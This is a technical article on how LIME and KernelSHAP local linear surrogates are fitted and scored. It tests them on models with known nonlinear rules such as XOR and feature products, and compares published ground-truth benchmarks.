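# Testing local linear surrogates on models with known nonlinear structure

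## How a local linear surrogate is fitted and scored

A local linear surrogate explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It is a small weighted linear model fitted to the original model's outputs near one input, using only queries and no access to the original model's internals. Its coefficients, called surrogate weights, are the explanation. Each feature has one weight, which is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tested on text and image classifiers.

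Suppose a black box has ten yes-or-no inputs and outputs the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two, which is 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. If the first is on and the second is off, the output is 1. Flipping either would change it to 0, so a fair explanation of the prediction has to name both. LIME at its default settings gives each a weight of about 0.04, even though flipping either changes the output by 1. The other eight inputs, which don't affect the output, get weights of around ±0.01 from sampling chance alone. A user would see a chart of ten short bars and probably conclude that nothing in particular drove the prediction.

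To test a surrogate on planted structure, the tester builds a black box around a known rule, works out from the rule what a correct explanation must contain (the ground truth), and compares the surrogate's explanation with it. If the model were instead trained on, say, hospital records, nobody would know the correct explanation, so nobody could call the surrogate's explanation wrong with much confidence. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) states that settings with a known rule allow a direct assessment of explanation quality. Indirect assessments are weaker. For example, two explanation methods can agree about a prediction and both be wrong, a point that Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, takes from earlier work on disagreement between methods.

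Oh also uses planted rules to separate the explainer's errors from the model's. Oh's own interaction detector reported no false interactions on the true functions. On models trained to imitate those functions, its precision in identifying interacting pairs was 0.86 to 0.91, since a trained model can pick up interactions that its data never contained. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) justify starting with toy rules in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* by asking how anyone could trust a method on a deep network if it fails on a simple linear model.

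### What a linear model leaves out

A model is additive in a feature when that feature contributes the same amount whatever values the others take. Oh writes this as f(x) = g(xᵢ) + h(the other features). Linear models are additive in every feature, with the further restriction that each contribution is a straight line, so x₁² + x₂ is additive but not linear. An interaction is a joint effect of two or more features that is not the sum of their separate effects. To measure one, Oh takes the explained input x and some other row of data, swaps feature i between them, and computes

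interaction = f(x) − f(x with the other row's feature i) − f(other row with x's feature i) + f(other row)

For a function f and two rows x and z, the interaction between feature i and the other features is f(x) − f(x with feature i from z) − f(z with feature i from x) + f(z). This is 0 for any function additive in feature i. For XOR, with x = (1, 0) and z = (0, 1), it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. A linear surrogate has no interaction term, so it cannot reproduce this value.

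A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one class to another. With two features, the boundary is a line or a curve on a plot of those features. A linear model has a straight boundary, so if the black box has a bent one, the surrogate can match it at best over a short stretch.

### LIME on tabular data

LIME first divides each numeric feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set. It then generates 5,000 samples by default, the first of which is the input being explained. For each of the others, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution, whose mean and spread come from the training data in the bin. Because LIME draws each feature independently, the samples lose any correlations between features in the training data, and LIME may query the black box on combinations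 of values that never occur in practice.

LIME then queries the model, recording the predicted number for a regression model or the probability of one class for a classifier. The package rejects classifiers that return only a label, so a planted rule such as XOR has to be supplied as probabilities of exactly 0 and 1.

LIME then sets the sampled values aside and records each feature as 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as the explained input (or has the same category, for a categorical feature) and 0 otherwise. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, illustrate this with two features, the first split into bins at 2 and 7 and the second at 0. If the explained input is (4, 2), the two columns become "first feature between 2 and 7" and "second feature at least 0". A sample at (5, −1) is recorded as (1, 0). Samples at (1.9, −1) and (100, −1) are both recorded as (0, 0),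 although 1.9 is just outside the first feature's bin and 100 is far from it.

LIME then weights each sample by its closeness to the explained input, using the kernel

π(z) = exp(−D² / 2σ²)

where D is the distance and σ the kernel width. With yes-or-no features, D² is simply the number of features on which the sample falls outside the explained input's bin. The LIME documentation gives the default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and the package's source file, *lime tabular*, computes exactly that. The published accounts don't all agree. For ten features the code gives 2.37. The formula in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, √(0.75d) with d the number of features, gives 2.74, and the one in an earlier paper by the same pair, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gives 7.5. The kernel has two versions as well. Ribeiro and colleagues print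 it without the 2 in the denominator, so anyone who puts the package's default width into their formula gets a narrower neighbourhood than the package does.

With the default kernel width, a sample with k of its d features outside the explained input's bins gets a weight of exp(−0.89·k/d). The explained input itself has a weight of 1. A typical sample, with three quarters of its features out of bin, has 0.51, and a sample that shares no bin with the input still has 0.41. These weights are the same for five features and for five hundred. The method's locality therefore comes mostly from the yes-or-no coding, which records whether each feature falls in the explained input's bin, and much less from the distance weighting.

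The surrogate is the linear function of the yes-or-no features that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w₀ − w₁z′₁ − … − w_d z′_d)² + λ · (w₁² + … + w_d²)

where f(z) is the black box's output on sample z and z′ is the coded version of z. This is a special case of the general objective in the 2016 paper, a loss that measures unfaithfulness near the input plus a penalty for complexity. The penalty here makes it a ridge regression, which pulls all weights slightly towards 0. With λ = 1 and 5,000 samples the pull is too small to see, according to Garreau and von Luxburg, and ordinary weighted least squares gives practically the same result. That changes for very narrow kernels, when nearly all the sample weights are close to 0 and the penalty starts to count.

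Finally, LIME shortens the explanation, by default to at most ten features. If the limit is above six, it fits all the features once, keeps those with the largest absolute weights and fits again on these alone. If the limit is six or fewer, it adds features one at a time. Features that are not selected do not appear in the explanation, so in tests that count recovered features, the selection step can matter as much as the fit.

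Garreau and von Luxburg prove a large-sample formula which implies that, when all features are kept, a feature's weight equals the weighted average output over samples inside the input's bin for that feature minus the weighted average over samples outside it. For the XOR rule these averages are 0.52 and 0.48, which gives the weight of 0.04. The weight doesn't reflect how the output varies within the bin, or whether the samples outside lie above or below it. Two inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation up to sampling noise, but moving an input across a quartile can change its explanation considerably.

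The method does well on the simplest rules. Garreau and von Luxburg show that if the black box is linear, each weight is proportional to the corresponding coefficient, and a feature that the black box doesn't use gets a weight of 0 apart from noise. For black boxes built from rectangular regions, such as decision trees, they found artefacts that could mislead a user.

A user can switch the binning off, and many experiments do. The surrogate is then fitted to the standardised raw values, and each weight is a local slope per training standard deviation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, had to switch it off to study how rounding people's ages into bins changes explanations, since LIME's default would already have binned the ages in the control condition. Depending on this setting, the same black box at the same input can have two different LIME explanations,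 both correct outputs of the software, so a test result means little unless the tester reports the setting. Sokol and colleagues criticise earlier experiments that compared a rival method with LIME after turning binning off, because this removes one of the two things that keep LIME's explanation local.

### Weighted R²

Along with the weights, LIME returns a fidelity score, which measures how closely the surrogate's outputs follow those of the black box over the neighbourhood. The score is a weighted R²:

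R² = 1 − Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)(f(z) − f̄)²

Here g is the surrogate and f̄ is the weighted mean of the black box's outputs. The numerator is the surrogate's error, and the denominator is the error of a constant model that predicts f̄. An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the black box exactly on the samples, and 0 means it does no better than the constant model.

A one-feature case is small enough to do by hand. Let the black box be f(z) = z², let the explained input be 1, and leave binning and the ridge penalty out. Take three samples, at 0, 1 and 2, with weights ½, 1 and ½. The outputs are 0, 1 and 4, and their weighted mean is (0 + 1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The weighted mean of the samples is 1. For the slope, multiply each sample's deviation from its mean by the deviation of its output, add these up with the weights, and divide by the weighted sum of squared deviations of the samples:

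slope = [½·(−1)(−1.5) + 1·(0)(−0.5) + ½·(1)(2.5)] / [½·1 + 1·0 + ½·1] = 2/1 = 2

The surrogate g(z) = 1.5 + 2(z − 1) has slope 2, which is also the true slope of z² at 1. Its values at z = 0, 1 and 2 are −0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, each 0.5 away from the black box's value. With weights of ½, 1 and ½, its weighted squared error is (½ + 1 + ½)·0.5² = 0.5. The constant prediction 1.5 has a weighted squared error of ½·2.25 + 1·0.25 + ½·6.25 = 4.5, so R² = 1 − 0.5/4.5 ≈ 0.89.

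Around 0, with samples at −1, 0 and 1, the black box z² outputs 1, 0 and 1. The fitted surrogate is a flat line, so R² is 0, even though the surrogate's slope exactly matches the slope of z² at 0. *s-LIME* (2022), a paper on a modified LIME, defines R² relative to how much the black box varies in the neighbourhood, and a flat surrogate explains none of that variation even when the correct slope is 0.

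The word "fidelity" has other meanings in this literature. When the important features are known in advance, the s-LIME paper also uses it for how well an explanation names them, measured by precision (the share of named features that are important) and recall (the share of important features that are named). This requires a ground truth, which ordinary users don't have, whereas R² requires only the black box's outputs. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) adds local concordance, which is computed only at the explained input and equals 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|, or 0 if that is negative. In the first example above, the black box returns 1 at the explained input and the surrogate returns 1.5, so the local concordance is 0.5, while the R² of the same fit is 0.89.

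Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the input, and proposed estimating faithfulness on the samples and showing it to the user. The developers of ELI5, a Python library that includes a version of LIME, advise against trusting an explanation when the surrogate fits badly. They add that a good fit doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since the generated samples may just be too easy and uniform. Patel treats R² as a diagnostic rather than a check of validity, having seen it stay nearly constant while the weights moved. The score can be low for a correct explanation (a false alarm), as with z² at 0, or high for a wrong one (a missed alarm). Only experiments in which the tester knows the right explanation can show how common each error is.

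### Where the weighted neighbourhood sits

With binning off, one short calculation does much of the work of predicting what a surrogate will report. Suppose LIME draws a feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s², and weights each sample by a Gaussian kernel of width σ around the explained value x. The weighted density at z is proportional to

exp(−z²/2s²) · exp(−(z − x)²/2σ²)

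Both exponents are quadratic in z, so their sum is quadratic too, and the product is again a normal curve. Collecting the z² terms gives 1/τ² = 1/s² + 1/σ² for its variance τ². The terms in z give its mean, m = xτ²/σ². Rearranged:

m = x·s²/(s² + σ²)  and  τ² = s²σ²/(s² + σ²)

*Explaining the Explainer*, by Garreau and von Luxburg, gives the same expressions for a general sampling mean and uses them to describe the fit to a linear black box. The paper prints the second expression under the symbol for a standard deviation, but its derivation gives a variance. With several independent features, the Gaussian kernel splits into one factor per feature, so the formulas hold for each feature separately with the same σ.

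The consequence is that the surrogate does not describe the black box around x. It describes the black box around m, which lies between x and the data mean, and the wider the kernel the nearer m is to the mean. LIME's default width grows with the number of features, so the shift does as well. For an input two standard deviations above the mean, with s = 1:

| Features | Default width σ | Centre of the neighbourhood m | Spread τ |
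|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 7.50 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

With a hundred features, the weighted neighbourhood of this input matches the whole data distribution to within a few hundredths. With many samples, the fitted slope is the covariance between feature and output over the weighted neighbourhood, divided by τ², the feature's variance there. For f(z) = z² this equals 2m, where m is the feature's mean over the same neighbourhood. The true slope at 2 is 4, but with ten features the default kernel width gives a fitted slope of 0.60.

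The shift arises because LIME centres its samples on the mean of the data. An option in the package, off by default, centres them on the explained input when binning is off. The sampling density and the proximity kernel are then normal curves with the same centre, so their product has that centre too. This gives m = x and leaves τ² unchanged. Amparore and colleagues describe LIME as centring its samples on the explained input, so anyone comparing published tests has to check which version each tester ran.

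### KernelSHAP

The main alternative to LIME in these experiments is KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It is also a weighted linear fit on yes-or-no features, but here "no" means that the feature takes a value from a background data set instead of its own. Unlike LIME's weights, KernelSHAP's do not fall with distance. A sample that keeps z of the M features gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, z)·z·(M − z)], where C(M, z) is the number of ways to choose z features out of M. With four features, this is 0.25 for keeping one or three and 0.125 for keeping two. For keeping none or all, the formula divides by zero, and Lundberg and Lee treat those two weights as infinite. This forces the surrogate to equal the background output when every feature is absent and the black box's output at x when every feature is present. LIME has no such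 constraint, so it can return 1.5 where the black box returns 1.

The coefficients from this fit are the Shapley values from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it joins the features already present, taken over all the orders in which features can join. Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), lists this equivalence between a regression and a game-theoretic average among the field's established reductions. In practice KernelSHAP also samples, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, and its results vary from run to run. In Patel's comparison, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP, although the two methods did not have equal sampling budgets. The exact match at x holds only for the complete list of features. If the user sees just the top few,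 the shortened sum may not equal the black box's output, as Amparore and colleagues observe.

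## How a test with a known answer is built

After choosing a rule, a tester can either write it as a few lines of code or train a model on data generated from it, and then have the explainer query the code or the model. When an explanation doesn't match the rule, the explainer is at fault if it queried the code. If it queried a trained model, the explanation may be correct, because the model may have learned something other than the rule. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example of the second case, a small neural network whose behaviour disagrees with the importance scores built into its training data.

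### The rule itself or a model trained on it

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes how a test with a known answer can reject a correct explanation. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model can then be very accurate while using only C and D. An explanation that correctly names C and D would fail a test that expects A and B.

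Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, trained a network on a two-feature rule and explained it with Shapley values. They then trained a second network on the same rule with four more inputs: two random mixtures of the original features and two noise features. The Shapley values changed a good deal, and adding up the parts did not recover the earlier values. The experiment can't show whether the second network relied on the mixtures or the explainer assigned credit incorrectly.

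Oh separates the two sources of error by running every test at both levels. The benchmark has eight rules over eight inputs, including a plain sum, a sum that includes a product (x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄), a three-way product and an XOR. The explainer queries the formula at the first level, and at the second it queries a random forest, a boosted-tree model or a neural network, each trained on 3,000 slightly noisy rows. The plain sum, x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄, has no interactions, and Oh's detector gave every pair of features a score of 0 on the formula. On the trained models, the largest pair score was 0.069 standard deviations of the output for the forest, 0.053 for the boosted trees and 0.023 for the network.

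Sampling error in the detector can't explain all of this. An exact calculation of interactions for tree models, which involves no such sampling, still gave 0.047 for the forest and 0.040 for the boosted trees. The trees contain small interactions that the rule lacks, probably because they approximate a slope with steps. Oh ran LIME only on real data sets, so these figures concern interaction detectors, but a surrogate that queries the same forest is fitted to the same steps.

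Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, argue for leaving training out. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, so a ground truth derived from the data is reliable only if the tester also controls the model. Their benchmark therefore contains small neural networks whose weights they set by hand, so that each network computes its rule exactly. The name refers to unit tests, the small checks that programmers write for one piece of behaviour at a time. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data, which shows how much error the training adds. For LIME, in the version from the Captum software library with an unregularised linear fit, the mean squared errors against the ground truth were:

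| Rule | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| A feature whose value of 0 matters | 0.000 | 0.247 |
| A yes-or-no feature that changes another's weight | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| A feature that cancels another | 0.179 | 0.253 |

In the second row, the error comes from the trained network, which was bad at predicting the rule it was trained on (a mean squared error of 1.1). In the third row, almost all of the error is present before any training, so it comes from the explainer or the definition of the right answer.

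On the cancellation rule, gradient-based methods did worse on the hand-built network (0.175) than on the trained one (about 0.06 for two of the three methods). Lee and colleagues attribute this to their construction, which forces internal gradients to 0. LIME isn't affected because it uses only the network's outputs, so it gives two networks that compute the same function the same explanation, up to sampling noise. For testing a surrogate, a formula in code therefore works as well as a hand-built network and is much easier to write.

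Lee and colleagues concede that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones. Agarwal and colleagues instead train the model, but on data designed to largely determine what an accurate model learns. Their generator draws well-separated clusters of points with independent features and gives each cluster its own list of influential features. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data will follow these lists. Lee and colleagues object to this guarantee because it weakens as accuracy falls. Another problem is that LIME's samples can fall between the clusters, where the model had no training data and may output anything.

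### Three right answers for one prediction

Even if the black box is a formula, the tester has to decide what counts as a correct explanation of it. Suppose the formula is f = x₁·x₂ + x₃ and the input is (1, 2, 1.5), which gives an output of 3.5.

The simplest ground truth is the set of features that the rule uses, here all three, unranked. Another is the local gradient times the input. The slopes at this point are 2 for x₁ (the value of x₂), 1 for x₂ (the value of x₁) and 1 for x₃. Multiplying each by its feature's value gives 2, 2 and 1.5. These add up to 5.5, more than the output, because the method counts the product once for each factor. A tester can also use the contribution of each additive term, as in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023). The product contributes 2 and x₃ contributes 1.5. LIME has no weight for a product, so the tester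 has to decide how to match the product term to single-feature weights. An even split gives 1, 1 and 1.5.

| Ground truth | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features used | yes | yes | yes | no order |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | x₁ and x₂ |
| Additive terms, product split evenly | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | x₃ |

An explanation that ranks x₃ first is wrong if the correct ranking is defined by the gradient, but right if it is defined by the additive terms. The black box doesn't determine which definition is better. The gradient version also depends on where a feature's zero lies, so recording a temperature in kelvin instead of Celsius would change that feature's importance without changing any prediction.

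*Towards Rigorous Interpretations* (Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue, 2021) defines the set of features separately for each input, as the smallest set whose values fix the output whatever values the other features take. At (0, 2, 1.5) the example outputs 1.5 for every possible x₂, so the set is x₁ and x₃. Gradient times input gives x₁ a 0 here because its value is 0, although changing it to 1 would raise the output from 1.5 to 3.5. The set also doesn't show how features combine. The paper notes that it can't distinguish x₁ + x₂ from x₁·x₂ when the inputs are spread uniformly.

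A choice of this kind probably accounts for part of LIME's error on the third rule in the XAI-Units comparison. In that rule, a continuous feature x has one weight when a yes-or-no feature c is 0 and another when c is 1. The ground truth comes from removing x first, by setting it to 0, and then removing c. Once x is 0, the output is 0 for either value of c, so c gets no credit, even though it determines x's weight. For example, if the weights are 1 and 2, x = 3 and c = 1, the output is 6, and the ground truth is 6 for x and 0 for c. The Shapley values, which average over both orders of removal, are 4.5 and 1.5. On the hand-built network, a method that estimates Shapley values has an error of 0.073 on this rule, and most of that error probably comes from the difference in definitions.

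### Scores, and what guessing earns

The score for this comparison means little unless the reader knows what score guessing would get. In the earlier XOR example, where the rule uses two of ten features, LIME gave weights of about 0.04 to the two true features and about ±0.01 to the eight noise features. This explanation gets very different results on three common scores.

| Score | Guessing | Best LIME could do | LIME on XOR |
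|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true features among the top two | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank correlation with the true importances | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share of absolute weight on noise features | 0.80 | near 0 | about 0.50 |

If k of the d features in a test are true features, an explanation that names k features at random finds, on average, a share k/d of the true ones. This chance level rises if the explanation can name more than k features. LIME names up to ten by default, so in a test with ten or fewer features it automatically finds all the true ones unless the tester shortens the list.

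Rank correlation compares two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1. Random orderings score 0 on average, but individual scores vary widely. Without ties, their standard deviation is 1/√(d − 1) for d features, which is 0.33 for ten features and 0.71 for three. With three features, a random ordering is perfect one time in six. Ties in the true ranking lower the highest score LIME can get. Suppose a model has two equally important features and eight noise features. The noise features all have a true importance of exactly 0, so they share a rank, but LIME's sampling noise always puts them in some order. LIME's best possible score is then 0.70, which a reader might easily take for a mediocre result.

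The share of weight on noise features, which don't affect the output, should be 0. An explainer that assigned weights at random would put 80% of the total on them, since they make up 80% of the inputs. LIME puts 50% there. But none of the three scores captures the mismatch between the weights of 0.04 that LIME gives the two relevant features and the change of 1 in the output when either is flipped.

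Some benchmarks include a baseline for chance. Agarwal and colleagues use an explainer that assigns importance at random. Barr and colleagues add noise features, drawn between −1 and 1. Any feature's importance is suspect if it falls below that of the noise features.

Results can also depend on what the tester already knows. Afchar and colleagues generated 1,000 tasks with two to eleven features in which a single feature settled the answer at each point they scored. The black box was the exact class probability, so no model was trained. They turned LIME's weights into a set of features using a threshold tuned on separate tasks. LIME then returned exactly the right feature in 32.4% of cases in its categorical setting and 10.6% in its continuous one. When they used their knowledge that the answer was a single feature and simply took the largest weight, the figures rose to 61.9% and 43.1%. Guessing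 would score about 20% if the tasks were spread evenly over the sizes, so LIME's weights carried information in both settings, but thresholding lost much of it. Shapley values scored 100% either way. On another 1,000 tasks, where the answer could be several features, Shapley values got 74.3% right, and LIME got 16.2% and 27.4% in its two settings.

### Three test sets

Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, built three data sets and used them to test LIME. Loan has 54 invented applicants described by job status, credit score and debt ratio, and the lender accepts an applicant if a formula's result reaches 32. Time and Distance come from equations for energy use in travel. Time has 504,000 rows, four features and seven classes, and Distance has 2.6 million rows, five features and ten classes. Networks trained on Loan, Time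 and Distance reached accuracies of 100%, 97% and 82%. For Time and Distance, the researchers applied LIME only to correct predictions.

Amiri and colleagues' ground truth is a set of weights in the same format as LIME's. For each input, they took the nearest rows of the real data by cosine similarity and fitted the same kind of ridge regression that LIME uses. Any difference from LIME's weights should then come from LIME's artificial samples or from the network's errors. The procedure doesn't match LIME exactly, because they describe LIME as choosing a set number of nearest samples, whereas the LIME package for tabular data keeps all its samples and weights them by distance.

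They scored how close the two sets of weights were (rescaled so that 1 is best), whether the second most important feature was right, and whether the whole order was right. On Loan, LIME got the second feature right in 32% of cases and the whole order in 17.9%. Random guessing with three features would give 33% and 16.7%, so LIME did about as well as chance. On Time, the two scores were 0.03 and 0.0008, far below the 0.25 and 0.042 expected from guessing with four features. Pure noise would give scores near chance, so this suggests a systematic difference between LIME's weights and the reference. The units are uncertain, though, because the paper gives 2.88 for the second-feature score on Distance, and a share cannot exceed 1.

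Closeness moved the other way, from 0.47 on Loan to 0.76 on Time and 0.82 on Distance. Amiri and colleagues gave LIME 25, 1,000 and 5,000 samples, and suggest that it improves with more. Within Loan, however, closeness was best, at 0.60, with only five samples. They traced this to the reference, in which between a third and a half of the weights were 0 because five rows are too few for a fit. LIME's small weights were close to those zeros. They rightly treat the result as an artefact, and it shows that an explanation can score well on distance by matching a bad reference.

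SENECA, a set of generators that Riccardo Guidotti published in 2021, produces classifiers from known rules or formulas, and the explainer queries these directly instead of a trained model. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues used it in *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) to compare LIME with their own explainer, ILLUME. To test feature importance, they generated five classifiers at each of five sizes and explained 2,048 inputs for each. They scored the explanations by cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the weights. It is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and averages 0 when the signs are random.

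LIME scored 0.420 with four features, 0.267 with eight and 0.102 with sixteen, all of them informative. Adding 16 noise features lowered its score to 0.076, and adding 48 lowered it to 0.054, so most of the fall came before any noise features were added. ILLUME also fell, from 0.588 to 0.077, so the larger tests are very hard. An ordinary logistic regression fitted to the original features reproduced only 73% to 78% of the classifiers' answers, so their boundaries are evidently not straight, although Piaggesi and colleagues call the classifiers linear. LIME's low scores therefore don't mean that it fails on linear models.

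*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, from September 2026, criticises most of these designs. It objects that OpenXAI and Barr and colleagues fix importance for the whole data set, independently of the model, when the explanations under test are local. This is fair to Barr and colleagues, who describe their ground truth as global, but less so to OpenXAI, whose lists differ between clusters. It also criticises the Loan, Time and Distance sets for being tied to LIME and assuming that LIME's kind of answer is correct. That is a weakness, since a reference made of linear weights can't reveal what linear weights leave out. Its objection to SENECA is that a classifier without a trained model inside can't test methods that need access to a model's internals. This doesn't affect tests of surrogates, since LIME needs no such access.

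The framework's own tabular test restricts each of three features to evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1, a hundredth apart. The label is 1 when

0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

and a neural network learns this almost perfectly. The true importance of a feature is the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one level. This needs no outside baseline and keeps every altered input inside the range of the training data. The score is the overlap between the true and the reported importances, with 1 as a perfect match. LIME came last of six methods, at 0.560, and the plain gradient came first, at 0.980.

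If the inputs are spread evenly and the network has learned the rule's proportions, a random three-way split of the importance would overlap the answer by about 0.6 on average, so LIME did no better than guessing. The gradient was almost certain to do well, because the change in output over a hundredth of a feature's range is practically the same measurement as the gradient.

### Average effects and importance

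The framework's LIME setting replaced features with 0, so its weights describe the effect of setting a feature to 0, while the ground truth describes the effect of lowering it by 0.01. The main objection to tests of this kind is that they penalise a surrogate for estimating something other than the ground truth. A linear surrogate's weights are average effects over a neighbourhood. For z² at an input of 2, the default kernel width with ten features gave a slope of 0.60, which is the correct average over the weighted samples, but the gradient there is 4. Afchar and colleagues accept that the relevant features depend on the task, so it is hard to call any one ground truth the right one.

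People read the weights as measures of importance rather than as averages. Amiri and colleagues explicitly take the feature with the highest coefficient to be the most important. LIME's developers did something similar in 2016, when they checked how many of a model's known important features the explanations recovered. A user who sees a bar of length 0 will conclude that the feature doesn't matter, and is unlikely to consider that it may have large effects that cancel out.

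The reply justifies checking whether a surrogate finds the features that the black box uses, since every reading of an explanation assumes that it does. It gives much less support for comparing the sizes of the weights with a gradient at a single point, because a user who wants the slope at that point should compute it directly. A low score on that comparison is evidence about LIME only if the tester also computes the average effect and shows that LIME missed it.

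A linear rule is a useful control because different definitions of a correct attribution agree on it. With a baseline of 0, its gradient times input equals the contribution of each term, and its average slope is the same in every neighbourhood. LIME's error on the hand-built weighted sum in XAI-Units was 0.000, so its larger errors appear on the other rules, where the definitions differ.

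## Features that multiply each other

The simplest rule that a linear surrogate cannot represent is the product of two features, f = x₁·x₂. The slope in x₁ is x₂, so raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative. No single weight for x₁ is right everywhere, but one can be right near a given input. Whether LIME recovers that weight depends on the neighbourhood's location and on whether the features are binned.

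### The product on raw inputs

Take LIME with binning off and independent features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted neighbourhood is a normal cloud centred at (m₁, m₂), with variance τ² in each feature. Write x₁ = m₁ + u and x₂ = m₂ + v, so that u and v are deviations from the centre. Then

x₁x₂ = m₁m₂ + m₂u + m₁v + uv

The first three terms form a linear function. The last term, uv, has no correlation with u or with v, because the two are independent and average 0, so a least-squares fit leaves all of it in the error. With many samples, the surrogate therefore gives x₁ the weight m₂ and x₂ the weight m₁. The linear terms have variance (m₁² + m₂²)τ² and the product term has variance τ⁴, which gives

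R² = (m₁² + m₂²) / (m₁² + m₂² + τ²)

For ten features at the default kernel width, with the other eight features playing no part, the results at four inputs are:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | True slopes | Surrogate weights | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 and 2 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.18 |
| (2, 0) | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0.30 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.05 |
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

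Each weight is the true slope multiplied by 0.15, which is 1/(1 + σ²). This factor is the same at every input, so the two weights have the right signs and order. With 5,000 samples, the eight unused features get weights of about ±0.015 by chance. At (1, 1), the two multiplying features have weights ten times as large, so a user would easily pick them out, even though R² is 0.05 and their weights are less than a sixth of the true slopes.

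The point (0, 0) is a saddle, where the output rises if both features move in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions. Both slopes are 0 there, so weights of 0 are correct as slopes. However, the explanation is the same as it would be if the black box ignored both features, even though the output is 1 at (1, 1) and −1 at (1, −1). A narrower kernel brings the weights closer to the true slopes at other inputs, but it changes nothing at the saddle because m₁, m₂ and R² are 0 at every kernel width.

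The results above assume that the features average 0. Suppose instead that both have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, as a price and a quantity might. At (3, 3) the surrogate's weights are 3 and 3, which are the true slopes, and R² is 0.96 because a product is nearly linear over a range well away from 0. At (5, 1) R² is still 0.96, but the surrogate's weights are 2.7 for x₁ and 3.3 for x₂, while the true slopes are 1 and 5. The features look almost equally influential, although x₂ has five times the local effect of x₁. Readers who take the weights as slopes at the input would get no warning of this from R².

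Rules that add a product to an ordinary term cause a different problem. For f = x₁x₂ + x₃, with all features again averaging 0, all three slopes at (1, 1, 1) are 1. The surrogate's weights are 0.15, 0.15 and 1, because the wide neighbourhood shrinks the slopes of the product but not the slope of the ordinary term. A user would see one dominant feature and a moderately good fit (R² = 0.55), and would have little reason to suspect that the other two features matter just as much.

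### The product with LIME's default bins

With binning on, a weight is the average output inside the input's bin minus the average outside it. Garreau and von Luxburg derive closed forms for this difference when the black box is additive (a sum of one-feature functions) or multiplicative (a product of them). LIME's explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of its explanations of each function, so the formulas also cover sums of such models. Decision trees and random forests are sums of rectangular boxes, each a product of yes-or-no functions of single features, and models with Gaussian kernels are sums of products of bell curves.

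For x₁x₂ the multiplicative formula reduces to

weight of x₁ = (average of x₁ inside its bin − average of x₁ outside it) × (average of x₂ over the neighbourhood)

Suppose there are ten standard normal features and the input is in the top quartile of both x₁ and x₂. LIME's sampler produces values averaging 1.38 in the top bin, 0.33 in the next, and −0.33 and −1.38 in the lower two. The average outside the top bin is therefore −0.46, and the first bracket is 1.38 + 0.46 = 1.84.

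The second bracket causes the problem because, at the default width, a sample loses only about 8.5% of its weight for each feature that falls outside the input's bin. This raises the weighted share of samples in the top bin only from 25% to 26.7%, so the average of x₂ over the neighbourhood is 0.267·1.38 − 0.733·0.46 ≈ 0.031. On raw values, an input at 1.38 would have a neighbourhood centred at 0.21, nearly seven times as far from 0.

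The weight of each multiplying feature is then 1.84 × 0.031 ≈ 0.057, but moving x₁ out of its quartile while x₂ stays in the top quartile lowers the output by 2.5 on average. With 5,000 samples, the weights of the unused features have a standard deviation of 0.036 around 0, and those of the two multiplying features vary by about 0.045 from run to run. Each multiplying feature has one of the two largest weights about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

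The weights on x₁ and x₂ are largest, at 0.057, when both features are in outer quartiles, which is true of only a quarter of inputs. Both weights fall to 0.014 if x₁ is in an outer quartile and x₂ in a middle one, and to 0.003 if both are in middle quartiles. For the three quarters of inputs without both features in outer quartiles, the signal is well below the noise. With Garreau and von Luxburg's slightly wider kernel, the largest weight falls from 0.057 to 0.043.

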